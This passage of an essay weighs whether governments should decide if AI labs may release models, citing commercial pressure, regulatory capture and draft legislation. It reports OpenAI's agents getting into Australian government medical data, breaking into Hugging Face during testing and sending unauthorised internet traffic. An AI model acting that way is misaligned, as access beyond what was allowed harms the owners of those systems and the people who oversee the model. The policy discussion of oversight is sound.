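Jackson thinks governments should assess each new model and decide whether a company may release it. He cites the commercial pressure on companies and OpenAI's record on disclosure. The company apparently took weeks to tell officials that its agents had got into Australian government medical data.

A government could help where safety teams are weakest. It can make one rule for every lab in its territory, so no lab falls behind a domestic rival by obeying. It is supposed to consider the interests of people who don't own shares in the company. It could also compel a lab to hand over evidence, whereas METR has to negotiate for it.

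But a government may depend on the companies for expertise. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that the regulator had largely let Boeing check itself. Two crashes killed 346 people. Governments can also share the belief about rivals, with China in place of a competing lab. An official convinced that the country must win the race may be no easier to persuade than an executive.

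A decision at release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during testing. To prevent similar incidents, a government would need authority over training and internal use, and inspectors who could monitor both.

Much would depend on the details of any law. Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, saying it would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Under a law like the one Calvin described, the government would formally have the final say but could seldom use it.

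The case for letting governments decide whether to stop is strong where a model threatens outsiders or where no lab will stop alone. Safety teams would still be needed, because people inside the labs will usually see the first signs of trouble, though even they may take time to understand them. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. Officials outside the company would have had even less information. A law that let officials decide would also need to give lab staff a protected way to reach them.
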